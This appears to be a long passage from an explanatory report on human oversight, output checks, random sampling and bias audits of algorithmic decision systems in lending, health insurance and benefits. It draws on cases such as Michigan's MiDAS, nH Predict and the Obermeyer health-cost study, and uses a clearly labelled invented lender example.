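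Green wants an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that any human oversight it plans works. He does not propose removing the reviewers or banning the algorithms, but the agency could adopt an algorithm only after the public had reviewed the justification and a democratic process had approved it. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency, though it would be slow, and it is less clear who would approve the model of a private lender like Larkfield.

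The EU's AI Act, which Green discusses as a draft, addresses part of the problem. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its outputs, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse outputs, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For most systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

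So the Act covers most of the conditions for useful review and explicitly mentions automation bias, but it sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A provider could supply a clear interface, an explanation and an override button, and a deployer could train its staff to use them, without either knowing whether the staff ever stop a wrong decision.

The EDPS goes further than Article 14 on this point, calling for standard measures of how well human oversight works and for outside auditors to examine how far operators rely on a system's outputs. It also lists the belief that explanations improve oversight among its flawed assumptions, because explanations usually describe how a system handles routine cases and may not show when a case is beyond what it can handle. It still recommends explainable systems, arguing that reviewers can't question a decision they know nothing about.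 Like Green, it insists that human oversight can't make up for a system that is defective or violates people's rights.

### Changing the reviewer's task

Defenders of human review can reply that reviewers often fail because organisations give them a badly designed task. The fourth apartment experiment offers some support for this. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues warned some of the 800 participants that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. These participants corrected the model's price more, and seeing the formula no longer had a significant effect on how well they did. The researchers think the formula had overloaded people with numbers and distracted them from the odd layout.

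A lender could add such warnings cheaply, but someone must be able to recognise the unusual cases in advance. A program can easily flag an applicant whose file lists an income of €9 million. It is much less likely to flag Larkfield's applicant, because two missed payments are ordinary.

Another remedy is to have reviewers make their own judgement before they see the system's. In the third apartment experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned that there would be a model. Those who then saw the model's formula corrected its mistakes about as well as those who didn't. The early estimates may not fully explain this result, because the experiment also changed what was on the screen when people made their final estimates, and participants were not randomly assigned between it and the earlier experiments. The EDPS notes that some radiology departments already encourage clinicians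 to decide before they see the system's recommendation.

The drawback is that the reviewer has to do the whole job herself, which removes much of the reason for having a model. Adding a second independent reviewer, which the EDPS calls the four-eyes principle, takes even more work. If each reviewer misses half of the errors, together they will miss only a quarter, provided their mistakes are unrelated. Their mistakes are likely to be related if both read the same misleading explanation.

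The EDPS cites research in which people who experienced a system's failures during training showed less automation bias afterwards, and it recommends showing operators examples of wrong outputs. Reviewers may still become less attentive after months without visible errors. Airports address this with Threat Image Projection, which unpredictably inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage and immediately shows screeners whether they missed one.

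### Planting errors in the review queue

A manager can use the same idea to find out whether explanations help her own staff. It works like this:

1. Prepare files in which the right decision is known and the evidence for it is in the file. Include errors in the facts the model uses and relevant facts that it doesn't use.
2. Prepare some files that senior colleagues have confirmed are sound, to measure how often reviewers raise false alarms.
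3. Mix both kinds into the normal queue, few enough that errors stay rare. Tell the staff that tests take place, but not which files they are.
4. For each file, pick half of the reviewers at random to see the model's explanation. The others see only its score and recommendation.
5. Record every response, and remove the files before anyone sends a letter or lends money.

Suppose ten Larkfield officers review about 6,000 applications in six months. The manager gives each of them 20 files with planted errors and 20 sound ones. Half of the errors are missed payments that belong to another customer, which the explanation names as the main reason for refusal. The other half are letters showing that an applicant has just lost her job, which the model can't read, so it recommends approval. The results are invented:

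| Planted files | Caught or stopped without explanation | Caught or stopped with explanation | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another customer's missed payment | 20 of 50 (40%) | 38 of 50 (76%) | +36 (+18 to +54) |
| Letter about a lost job | 22 of 50 (44%) | 16 of 50 (32%) | −12 (−31 to +7) |
| All errors | 42 of 100 (42%) | 54 of 100 (54%) | +12 (−2 to +26) |
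| Sound files wrongly stopped | 6 of 100 (6%) | 8 of 100 (8%) | +2 (−5 to +9) |

The total shows a modest improvement that could be due to chance. The separate rows show that the explanation clearly helped officers find false entries, because it told them which entry to check. It may also have drawn their attention away from the letters, though 50 files in each group are too few to be sure. The intervals are somewhat too narrow because they treat every file as independent, even though some officers are more careful than others.

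If 50 of 1,000 applicants had a false entry of this kind, officers would, at these rates, miss about 30 of them without explanations and 12 with them. That is a good reason to keep the explanations. To deal with the letters, the manager could have officers read the documents and record a provisional decision before seeing anything from the model. The manager could then repeat the test.

She can add other comparisons. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* randomly assigned 101 physicians to receive no AI advice, the model's standard output, or one of two kinds of explanation. A group of officers who see no score would show whether they would have caught the errors without the model. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* shuffled the reasons for recommended insulin doses in ten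 cases without telling the clinicians. If Larkfield's officers accepted shuffled reasons as readily as real ones, they would not be using the explanations to judge the output.

The test covers only the kinds of error that the manager thinks of, and planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones. She should also compare the planted errors with those that staff find in a sample of finished decisions. Even a rough result is better than assuming that review works. If officers still miss half of the letters after she has changed the procedure, Larkfield can't claim that human review keeps it from lending to people who have just lost their jobs. In that case, it should send every file with such a letter to a specialist before the model's recommendation takes effect.

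## Checking outputs case by case and by sample

An output check compares a model's decision with something outside the model, such as a fixed rule, a second model or a person's judgement. Sending a specialist every file that contains a letter about a lost job is one example. An output check misses any error that the outside source shares with the model.

### Stopping wrong decisions before they take effect

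The check that takes the least work is a limit on what the software may do without a person involved. Larkfield could block any refusal that counts a missed payment recorded under a different date of birth. A programmer can write that rule in a day, it applies to every application, and it would have caught the error in the applicant's file. But somebody has to think of the error first, and the bureau has to supply the dates of birth, because her file looks ordinary without them.

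A second model can catch errors that nobody has listed. Suppose Larkfield switches to a complex model but keeps its old formula running alongside, and the two disagree about 80 of 1,000 applications. Staff who read those 80 files will probably notice if a software update has scrambled one of the new model's inputs. They won't notice the false entry in the applicant's bureau file, because both models use that file. A disagreement also doesn't show which model is right. If the complex model is more accurate, staff who side with the old formula will make the decisions worse.

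Many organisations refer a case to a person when the model's prediction is uncertain. In its trial month, Larkfield's model would have refused 180 good borrowers and approved 80 people who defaulted. If Larkfield had referred everyone with a predicted default probability between 10% and 40%, staff would have seen 200 of those 260 cases, but they would have had to read half of all applications. A narrower band, from 15% to 25%, would have given staff fewer applications to read but would have missed the applicant, whom the model put at 27%. Without the false entry, her predicted probability would have been 18%, which is inside the band. The model calculates its uncertainty from its inputs, so the false entry that caused her refusal would also have kept her file from a reviewer.

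In a blind second decision, a person decides the case from the documents without seeing the model's score or recommendation, so automation bias can't affect her. She may spot a letter the model can't read, but she will repeat any error in the documents unless she collects the facts again from their source. Because she has to do the whole job herself, this method suits rare and serious decisions, or a small sample of the rest. She is sometimes wrong, so when she and the model disagree, a third person should settle the case without knowing which answer came from the model.

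### Sampling finished cases at random

Limits, second models and referral rules pick out unusual cases, so Larkfield needs a random sample to find out how often its ordinary decisions are wrong. A reviewer can check whether the facts in each sampled case were right and whether Larkfield applied its own rules to them, but because of the selective labels problem, she can't check whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

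Suppose 1% of decisions are wrong. The chance that one random case is sound is 0.99, and the chance that n random cases are all sound is 0.99ⁿ. To find at least one error with 95% probability, Larkfield needs

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

which means 299 cases. At 20 minutes each, that is about 100 hours of work. The number hardly depends on how many decisions Larkfield makes, so sampling is relatively cheap for a large lender.

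If Larkfield checks 300 cases and finds no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate p is 0.99%, found by solving (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives almost the same answer. Even with no errors in the sample, nearly 100 of 10,000 refusals could be wrong. If Larkfield finds 12 errors instead, its best estimate is 4%, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 7%. It would need roughly four times as many cases to halve the width of that interval.

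All of this assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see, but Larkfield's officers caught only about half of the planted errors. At that detection rate, reviewers must check 598 cases to have a 95% chance of finding an error, and a sample of 300 in which they find no errors shows only that the error rate is below about 2%.

A sample of all refusals can also miss a small group with a serious problem. Suppose the bureau matched most of Larkfield's refused applicants to their records by name and date of birth, but matched 500 of them by name alone. Larkfield samples each group separately:

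| How the bureau matched the record | Refusals | Sampled | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name and date of birth | 9,500 | 300 | 6 | 2% |
| Name only | 500 | 300 | 60 | 20% |

An ordinary sample of 300 from all 10,000 refusals would have included about 15 people from the second group and about three of their errors, which a manager could easily put down to bad luck. To get the overall rate from the separate samples, Larkfield has to weight each group by its size: 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9%. Combining the samples without weighting would give 66 errors in 600 cases, or 11%, which is far too high. Sampling the groups separately requires another 300 reviews for each additional group.

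### When experts disagree about what is wrong

Some outputs can be checked against a definite answer, such as whether a missed payment belongs to another customer. There is often no such answer when the question is whether a patient needed two more weeks in a rehabilitation centre, and two competent doctors may disagree. An insurer that samples its refusals should therefore write down the standard beforehand and have two doctors review each sampled file without seeing the insurer's decision or each other's.

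Suppose two doctors review the same 300 refusals. Both fault nine, and each faults six more that the other accepts. The insurer should report that between 3% and 7% of refusals were wrong. The doctors' 96% agreement across all the files is less reassuring than it sounds, because they agreed on only nine of the 21 refusals that either of them faulted.

The insurer should also find out why the doctors disagreed on the 12 cases. If these are differences of opinion, a third doctor can settle them, though the cases remain arguable. If one doctor overlooked something each time, both probably overlooked other errors. Each doctor found 15 errors and nine were the same, so together they found 21. If they overlook errors independently, the total is about 15 × 15 / 9 = 25, and both missed about four.

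### Why appeals are a poor sample

The people who appeal are not a random selection, so appeals are a poor measure of accuracy, though managers are tempted to use them as one because they cost nothing extra to count. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 applicants and 4% of the refusals are wrong. If 10% of the wrongly refused applicants and 1% of the rest appeal, and the lender decides every appeal correctly, 40 of the 136 appeals will succeed. That is a success rate of about 29%, far above the 4% of refusals that were wrong.

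| | Refusals | Appeals | Appeals that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused | 400 | 40 | 40 |
| Rightly refused | 9,600 | 96 | 0 |
| All | 10,000 | 136 | 40 |

The overturn rate is 29% (40 of 136), seven times the error rate. The figures omit the other 360 people who were wrongly refused.

Dividing the overturn rate by seven won't work for another lender. If 20% of refusals were wrong and 6% of rightly refused applicants appealed, 200 of 680 appeals would be justified, which is also 29%. The overturn rate can also fall without any drop in wrong refusals. If 5% of the first lender's rightly refused applicants appealed, its overturn rate would fall to about 8%, with the same 400 people wrongly refused.

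### Denials in US Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to the government's own Medicare for older and disabled Americans. They usually require the insurer's approval, called prior authorization, before expensive treatment. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers denied 4.1 million requests in whole or in part, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers partly or fully reversed 80.7% of the denials appealed. These figures cover all denials, including those that involved no algorithm.

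The reversals amount to about 380,000 cases, or 9% of all denials. They don't show that four-fifths of all denials were wrong, because nobody reviewed the large majority that went unappealed. A reversal doesn't always mean the denial was a mistake, either. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied later. Overturn rates ranged from 51.0% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene, but an overseer can't tell which insurer makes more mistakes without knowing who appealed.

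The HHS Office of Inspector General, which audits federal health programmes, reviewed a random sample of 247 prior authorization denials for *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). Fifteen of the largest insurers had issued the denials in one week of June 2019. Coding experts read every file, and physicians read the medical records in some of them. They found that 33 of the denied requests (13%) had met Medicare's coverage rules. That share is far lower than the success rate of appeals, which KFF put at more than eight in ten for the same year.

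AHIP, the insurers' trade association, called the report misleading because insurers had approved 95% of requests in 2018 (ThinkAdvisor, *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials*, 2022). AHIP's figure is a share of all requests, while the report's 13% is a share of denials. If 5% of requests are denied and 13% of those denials are wrong, insurers wrongly deny about one request in 150, which is a small share of requests but affects a large number of patients. Insurers seldom corrected these errors, reversing only about 3% of the sampled denials, according to Advisory Board (2022).

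The 2019 error rate may not hold today. If it were still 13%, about 530,000 of the denials in 2024 would have been wrong. If all 380,000 reversals corrected such errors, around 70% of the wrongly denied patients must have appealed, which is unlikely when so few people appeal. So either the error rate has risen or many reversals were based on new documents, and only another random sample could show which.

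Two lawsuits allege that insurers let an algorithm drive such denials. In 2023, the families of two deceased UnitedHealth members sued over nH Predict, a tool that projects how many days of rehabilitation a patient will need. They allege that the company used it to deny care that the members' policies covered. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*, UnitedHealth calls the tool "a guide", while STAT reported that managers told clinical staff to keep stays within 1% of the projected days. If STAT is right, those employees were not an independent check on the tool, because their target discouraged them from departing from its projections.

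A judge dismissed several claims against UnitedHealth but let those about breach of contract and good faith proceed (Becker's Payer Issues, *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*). In March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over a broad range of documents, and the *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows that both sides were still arguing over damages that August. In a similar suit against Humana over the same tool, a judge also dismissed some claims and allowed others (BenefitsPRO, 2025). The central allegations remain unproven. Blind review of a random sample of denials would test them better than counting successful appeals.

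### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using software called MiDAS to find people who had obtained benefits by fraud. A contractor had recommended automation because "staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud", according to the *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The court's account, from 2020, describes how a fully automated case ran:

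1. The software compared the wages that employers reported for each quarter with the benefits the agency had paid. If an employer gave no weekly figures, the software divided the quarter's pay equally among its 13 weeks.
2. If pay and benefits seemed to overlap, it flagged the case and sent a questionnaire, either by post or to the claimant's online account. The email alerting online claimants didn't mention fraud.
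3. If no answer came within 10 days online or 14 by post, the software recorded intentional fraud. It did the same if the claimant chose one of three listed reasons for believing she was entitled to benefits, including "I needed the money", even if she denied giving false information.
4. It sent notices demanding repayment, a penalty of two or four times the amount, and interest of 1% a month.
5. If she didn't appeal within 30 days, it demanded payment and then intercepted her tax refunds. If those weren't enough, the agency took money from her wages.

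Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the other eight weeks. The software would credit her with $500 in each of the 13 weeks, so she would appear to have hidden eight weeks of wages. The agency's letter might go to an old address, because the software reviewed claims up to six years back and kept using addresses even after the post office had returned mail sent there. Michigan law defined fraud as an intentional misstatement, but the software could not establish intent.

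Claimants sued in April 2015, and the agency switched off automatic fraud decisions that August. It later reviewed every fraud finding from the period that nobody had appealed. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

| How the agency first decided the case | Cases | Share of fraud findings reversed |
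|---|---|---|
| By computer program | 40,195 | 85% |
| Begun by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | about 70% |

The often-cited error rate of 93% comes from an earlier, partial review. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the state had reviewed 22,427 of 53,633 flagged cases and found no fraud in 20,965. Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* applies the 93% to all of the more than 60,000 determinations, which the complete review doesn't support. A random sample of 22,427 cases would almost always come within one percentage point of the true rate, so the cases reviewed first probably had a higher error rate than the rest, unless the reviewers changed their standard.

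A reversal also didn't always mean that the claimant owed nothing. The state maintained that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud. However, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency had averaged wages over a quarter in 72% of the reversals up to that point. It reversed these fraud findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which many didn't, so nobody ever established whether some claimants had been overpaid.

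Even the number of automated decisions is in dispute. In connection with the lawsuit, the agency estimated that only about 14.8% of the determinations potentially came from "auto-adjudication", but its review attributed 64% of the unappealed cases to the computer. The two figures are evidently based on different definitions, and an overseer who accepted the lower one could leave most of the computer's decisions out of her sample.

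The state was refunding more than $20.8 million by August 2017. In 2022, Michigan's Supreme Court ruled four to three that claimants could sue for damages (Bloomberg Law, *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings*, 2022). A court approved a separate $20 million settlement in January 2024. In 2023, a federal appeals court held that two of the agency's supervisors were immune, but did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional.

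Appeals did give a warning. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that reached them, and that the backlog of appeals of all kinds passed 26,000 in April 2015. But only about 7% of the fraud cases were resolved through appeals, and people who never received a notice could hardly contest it. Appeals are also slow, so the software had been issuing findings for well over a year by the time the backlog was visible.

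A random sample would have exposed the problem in the first week. Before posting any notices, the agency could have drawn ten of the computer's findings and asked an experienced examiner what evidence showed that each claimant meant to deceive. If 85% of the findings were unsound, the chance that the first three would all pass was 0.15³, or about 0.3%. An output limit forbidding any finding of fraud based on silence alone would have prevented many of the unsound findings, and reviewers later overturned every finding made on that basis.

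However, the examiner would have had to apply the law rather than the program's own rules. Agency staff sometimes made fraud determinations themselves by following the same decision trees as the software. An examiner who checked only whether MiDAS had followed those trees could have approved all ten.

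## Auditing a system for errors and discrimination

An auditor, like an examiner of Michigan's fraud findings, needs a standard from outside the system. She needs to choose it before she sees any results. She then secures access, runs tests, reports what she found, and later checks whether anyone acted on it.

### Setting the question and the criteria

An audit needs a more specific question than "Is the model fair?" Larkfield's auditor could ask whether, among everyone who applied in the trial month, the model's refusal rate for good borrowers was more than five percentage points higher in group B than in group A. This question specifies the people, period and error to examine, and how large a gap counts as a failure. To answer it, she would need to request data on who repaid.

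An auditor should write down her criteria before she runs a test. If she compares 20 subgroups with a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, if the comparisons are independent. A firm can exploit the same effect by trying several measures and publishing the one it passes. If she suspects that the firm's interests conflict with the public's, she should choose criteria on which the firm and the public would disagree, as the work on targeted summaries recommends.

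She also has to decide whose decisions to audit. If loan officers reverse more of the model's refusals in group A than in group B, Larkfield's final decisions may be more unequal than its scores, and an audit of the scores alone would miss this.

### What each level of access permits

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can submit inputs and see the outputs. White-box access adds the model's internal workings, and "outside-the-box" access adds the material around it, such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. For decisions about people, it helps to list the records of real cases separately:

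| What the auditor gets | What she can find out | What she still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box access | How the decision changes when she changes one fact in an invented application | Whether the decisions were right, and what happens in cases she didn't think to try |
| Records of real decisions and outcomes | Selection rates, error rates and calibration for each group | Why the groups differ, and what refused applicants would have done |
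| Training data, documentation and internal tests | What the developers chose to predict, and which problems they knew about | Whether the documents describe the system that is running |
| The model itself | The whole calculation, including parts that few test cases would trigger | Whether the calculation matches what happens to real people |

Suppose Larkfield's auditor has only black-box access and submits 1,000 pairs of applications, identical except that one comes from group A and the other from group B. She will find no difference in any pair, because the model doesn't use group membership. Yet the trial month showed a large gap between the groups' false positive rates. Complete access to the formula wouldn't reveal the gap either, so she needs the records.

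Casper and colleagues add that black-box testing can prove a system has a fault by finding an example, but can't prove it has none. A developer who knows the test cases can also adjust the outputs for those cases without fixing the fault. An auditor can make this harder by rerunning a random sample of past applications and comparing the results with the letters applicants received.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a more favourable view of black-box access. It argues that every audit should have at least that much, because the auditor then observes the system itself rather than someone's description of it. Both papers treat black-box access as a starting point, however, and Casper and colleagues wrote mainly about large generative models, where white-box access lets auditors search for inputs that trigger harmful behaviour. For a credit score or a hospital's ranking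 of patients, good records of outcomes usually matter more than the model's weights.

Firms object that auditors could leak trade secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that an auditor can run tests through an interface that prevents her from copying the model, or work on the firm's premises, as nuclear inspectors do. Financial auditors already work under confidentiality clauses. These arrangements answer most of the objection, but a firm that isn't legally obliged to grant access still has good reason to limit it. The auditor's report should therefore state what access she had, since a finding of no discrimination is weak evidence if she could only submit invented applications.

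### Testing selection rates

The simplest test of discrimination compares the groups' selection rates. Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants in group A, or 60%, and 92 of 200 in group B, or 46%. The ratio of the two rates is

0.46 / 0.60 ≈ 0.77

In 1978, US agencies adopted guidelines for hiring tests that treat a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) as a warning sign, and auditors have used that figure ever since. This lender's ratio is just below the threshold, and four more approvals in group B would have raised it to exactly 0.8.

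To see how much chance could have affected the result, the auditor calculates a 95% interval. She works with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is

√[(1 − 0.46) / 92 + (1 − 0.60) / 600] ≈ 0.081

The interval runs from 0.77 × e^(−1.96 × 0.081) to 0.77 × e^(1.96 × 0.081), or about 0.65 to 0.90. The whole interval is below 1, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap. But it includes values on both sides of 0.8, so the auditor has strong evidence that the lender approves the groups at different rates and only weak evidence that it fails the four-fifths test. With ten times as many applicants in each group and the same approval rates, the interval would narrow to about 0.73 to 0.81, which still includes 0.8.

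The ratio of approval rates can also hide a difference in refusal rates. If a lender approves 98% of group A and 96% of group B, the ratio is 0.98, close to parity, but people in group B are twice as likely to be refused. An auditor should report the rates and the number of applicants along with the ratio.

### Why fairness measures conflict

A lender accused of unequal selection rates will usually reply that the groups repay at different rates. Error rates and calibration take repayment into account, but Larkfield's trial month shows why it is difficult to require all three measures to be equal across groups. Of its applicants, 17% defaulted in group A and 25% in group B. The model was roughly calibrated, in the sense that people who received the same decision defaulted at similar rates in each group. About 11% of the people it approved defaulted in both groups, and of those it would have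 refused, 38% defaulted in group A and 42% in group B. Yet its error rates differed widely between the groups.

Now suppose Larkfield adjusts its decisions until the error rates are equal, with a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 40% in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers approved | 400 of 500 | 240 of 300 |
| Defaulters approved | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
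| Selection rate | 73% | 70% |
| Default rate among people approved | 9% | 14% |

Approval now means something different in each group, and the selection rates are still unequal. Larkfield would have to approve about 13 more people in group B to equalise them, which would make the error rates unequal again.

No cleverer model would remove the conflict entirely, because the measures are tied together by arithmetic:

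false positive rate = [d / (1 − d)] × [(1 − r) / r] × (1 − false negative rate)

Here d is the share of the group that defaults, and r is the share of refused people who would have defaulted. If two groups have the same r and the same false negative rate but a different d, their false positive rates must differ unless the model predicts perfectly.

Lenders can overuse this point. If Larkfield's refusals had been as reliable in group B as in group A, and it had missed the same share of defaulters in both groups, the formula would give false positive rates of 15% and 25%, a gap of 10 points. Larkfield's actual gap was 20 points. A lender that blames a gap on the conflict between measures should have to show how much of the gap the conflict explains.

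The auditor still has to choose a measure, and the choice depends on what the decision is for. Larkfield harms good borrowers when it refuses them, so the false positive rate is a natural place to start. In a programme meant to help the sickest patients, it makes more sense to check whether people with the same score are equally sick.

### A health algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, is the best-known audit of a medical algorithm. US hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to choose the patients. The study examined one widely used product. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year.

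The researchers worked with a large academic hospital and had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. Few auditors have as much access as they did to the software's inputs, its scores and what its developers had trained it to predict, along with the patients' later diagnoses, laboratory results and costs. The hospital automatically put forward everyone scoring in the top 3% and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

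A test of selection rates would not have shown a disadvantage for Black patients. They accounted for about 12% of the yearly records but 17.7% of those in the top 3%, so they were roughly 1.6 times as likely as White patients to qualify automatically. The software also predicted patients' costs accurately. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 a year on average and White patients $34,059.

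Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem only when they compared the scores with patients' health. At the score where patients qualified automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

The developers had trained the software to predict the cost of care, as was standard in the industry, and hospitals used the prediction as a measure of need. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All of the patients had insurance, so the researchers point to other obstacles to care, such as transport and work, and to distrust or bias between patients and doctors. Software that predicted cost accurately was therefore bound to underestimate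 how sick Black patients were, even though it did not use race as an input.

The researchers estimated the effect of the hospital replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients in the top 3% would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%. The calculation uses illnesses recorded during the year the software was meant to predict, which would not be available to any model in advance, so the figure does not show the effect of fixing the software, although people often quote it that way.

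A second experiment better shows what a real fix could achieve. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the hospital's data, again without race, and changed only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of each model's top 3% of patients when it predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The chronic conditions model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

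HealthExec reports that retraining the software to predict a combination of health and cost reduced the bias by 84%, and that the researchers began an unpaid collaboration to improve it further. Auditors with less data may be able to look for the same fault. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that its developers tested on this problem with only 1,024 patients, about 3% of the data they had.

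### Why examining inputs is a poor substitute

The hospital's software would have passed any inspection that only checked whether race was an input. Gillis (2022) argues in *The Input Fallacy* that such inspections are misguided in lending too. She tests three ways of controlling a credit model's inputs on a simulated lender. The lender learns from 2,000 real mortgage applications, with more than 40 facts about each, but the defaults are simulated.

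1. **Forbid protected traits.** Goldman Sachs defended the Apple Card this way, by saying that its algorithms did not know a customer's gender. But Gillis's models could predict applicants' age and marital status from the remaining facts, so leaving a trait out doesn't stop a model from using it.
2. **Forbid proxies as well.** Nobody agrees on what counts as a proxy. Postcodes are the usual suspect, yet in Gillis's data the ordinary facts on a mortgage application predicted race better than postcodes did.
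3. **Allow only inputs on an approved list.** The traditional inputs can still act as proxies. The list also makes predictions less accurate, and it keeps out people without formal credit histories, who are disproportionately from racial minorities.

Forbidding a system to use a protected trait can widen the gap between groups, because the same fact may mean different things in different groups. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* describes a model that underestimated Black participants' risk when it ignored race, because their reports of family illness were less complete. When the researchers included race, the share of Black participants placed in the high-risk half rose from 66.1% to 74.4%, which could give more of them access to screening.

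Gillis wants regulators to run a lender's finished pricing rule on a set of hypothetical borrowers. They could then check whether the rule treats similarly situated people alike, and whether it widens or narrows the gaps that existed under the lender's previous method.

She is right that a regulator can't predict a complex model's effects from its list of inputs. But answering her first question still requires a judgement about inputs, because someone has to decide which characteristics make two borrowers similarly situated. If Larkfield's auditor includes years in the current job, she will compare group B borrowers who have short job histories with group A borrowers who also have short ones, and much of the gap may disappear from her results. Whether it should disappear depends on whether job history belongs among those characteristics. The test also can't produce error rates, because hypothetical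 borrowers never repay or default.

Examining how a model works is more useful after an outcome test has found a disparity. Obermeyer and colleagues found one by looking at health outcomes, but they could explain and correct it only because they knew what the software predicted.

### Reporting the results and following them up

An auditor's report should state which version of the model she tested, what access she had, and every measure she calculated (including those the firm passed), with its margin of error. It should also name someone at the firm to fix each fault and give a deadline. Earlier results may not hold for a corrected model, so she needs to repeat the original test on it and check that the correction hasn't created a gap somewhere else.

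How much anyone can trust the report depends on the auditor's independence. A bank's own model validators may be excellent, but they work for the bank. Outside auditors can have a similar problem, and it helps to ask about three things:

- **Who pays?** The firm usually does, as in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues describe how US law responds there: auditors must register with an oversight board, follow common standards and avoid conflicts of interest. Algorithm auditors have no comparable regime.
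- **Who selects the auditor?** If the firm chooses, an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could choose from a list, or the firm and its critics could agree on someone.
- **Who may publish?** If the firm can suppress the report, the public will mostly see good results. The auditor should be free to publish her findings, leaving out only specific secrets that both sides identified at the start.

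The American lender Upstart went further than most firms by agreeing to an outside review of its model. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, compared the loans Upstart offered to hypothetical applicants who were identical except for their college. It reported that a graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would pay more than a graduate of New York University. Upstart disputed the criticism but agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to have a civil rights law firm, Relman Colfax, examine its model as an independent monitor.

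The monitor published four reports between 2021 and 2024. It found that Upstart approved Black applicants at significantly lower rates, and it looked for an alternative model that would narrow the gap while still predicting defaults well. According to the final report, the monitor and Upstart couldn't agree on whether the alternative was accurate enough.

This kind of dispute is hard to settle by testing. If the two models differ in accuracy by less than the margin of error, the lender can't show that the fairer one is worse, nor can the monitor show that it is equally good. Even a small loss of accuracy could be expensive across thousands of loans. It would have helped to agree beforehand how much accuracy the lender should give up for a given reduction in the gap. The monitorship's arrangements for selection and publication were strong, but the monitor had no power to make Upstart change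 its model.

A state attorney general does have such power. In July 2025, Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. The attorney general alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for unequal effects. One model used the average default rate at the applicant's college, which she said disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, and a separate rule automatically refused people who lacked at least a green card. The case settled without a trial, so no court ruled on the allegations. Earnest had to introduce written controls, test its models for unlawful disparities and report to the attorney general on its compliance.

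Both cases began with information about colleges. An auditor can use a suspicious input like this to decide where to start, but still has to examine outcomes to determine whether the college data disadvantaged Black applicants.

### New York City's mandatory audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is one of the first laws to require audits of this kind. It covers software that largely makes or replaces an employer's decision about whom to hire or promote, and the city has enforced it since July 2023. According to Thrift's *The NYC Local Law 144 Bias Audit Just Got Real* (2026), an employer must have an independent bias audit, publish a summary of the results and give candidates ten business days' notice. The employer must repeat the audit every year and faces civil penalties for violations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

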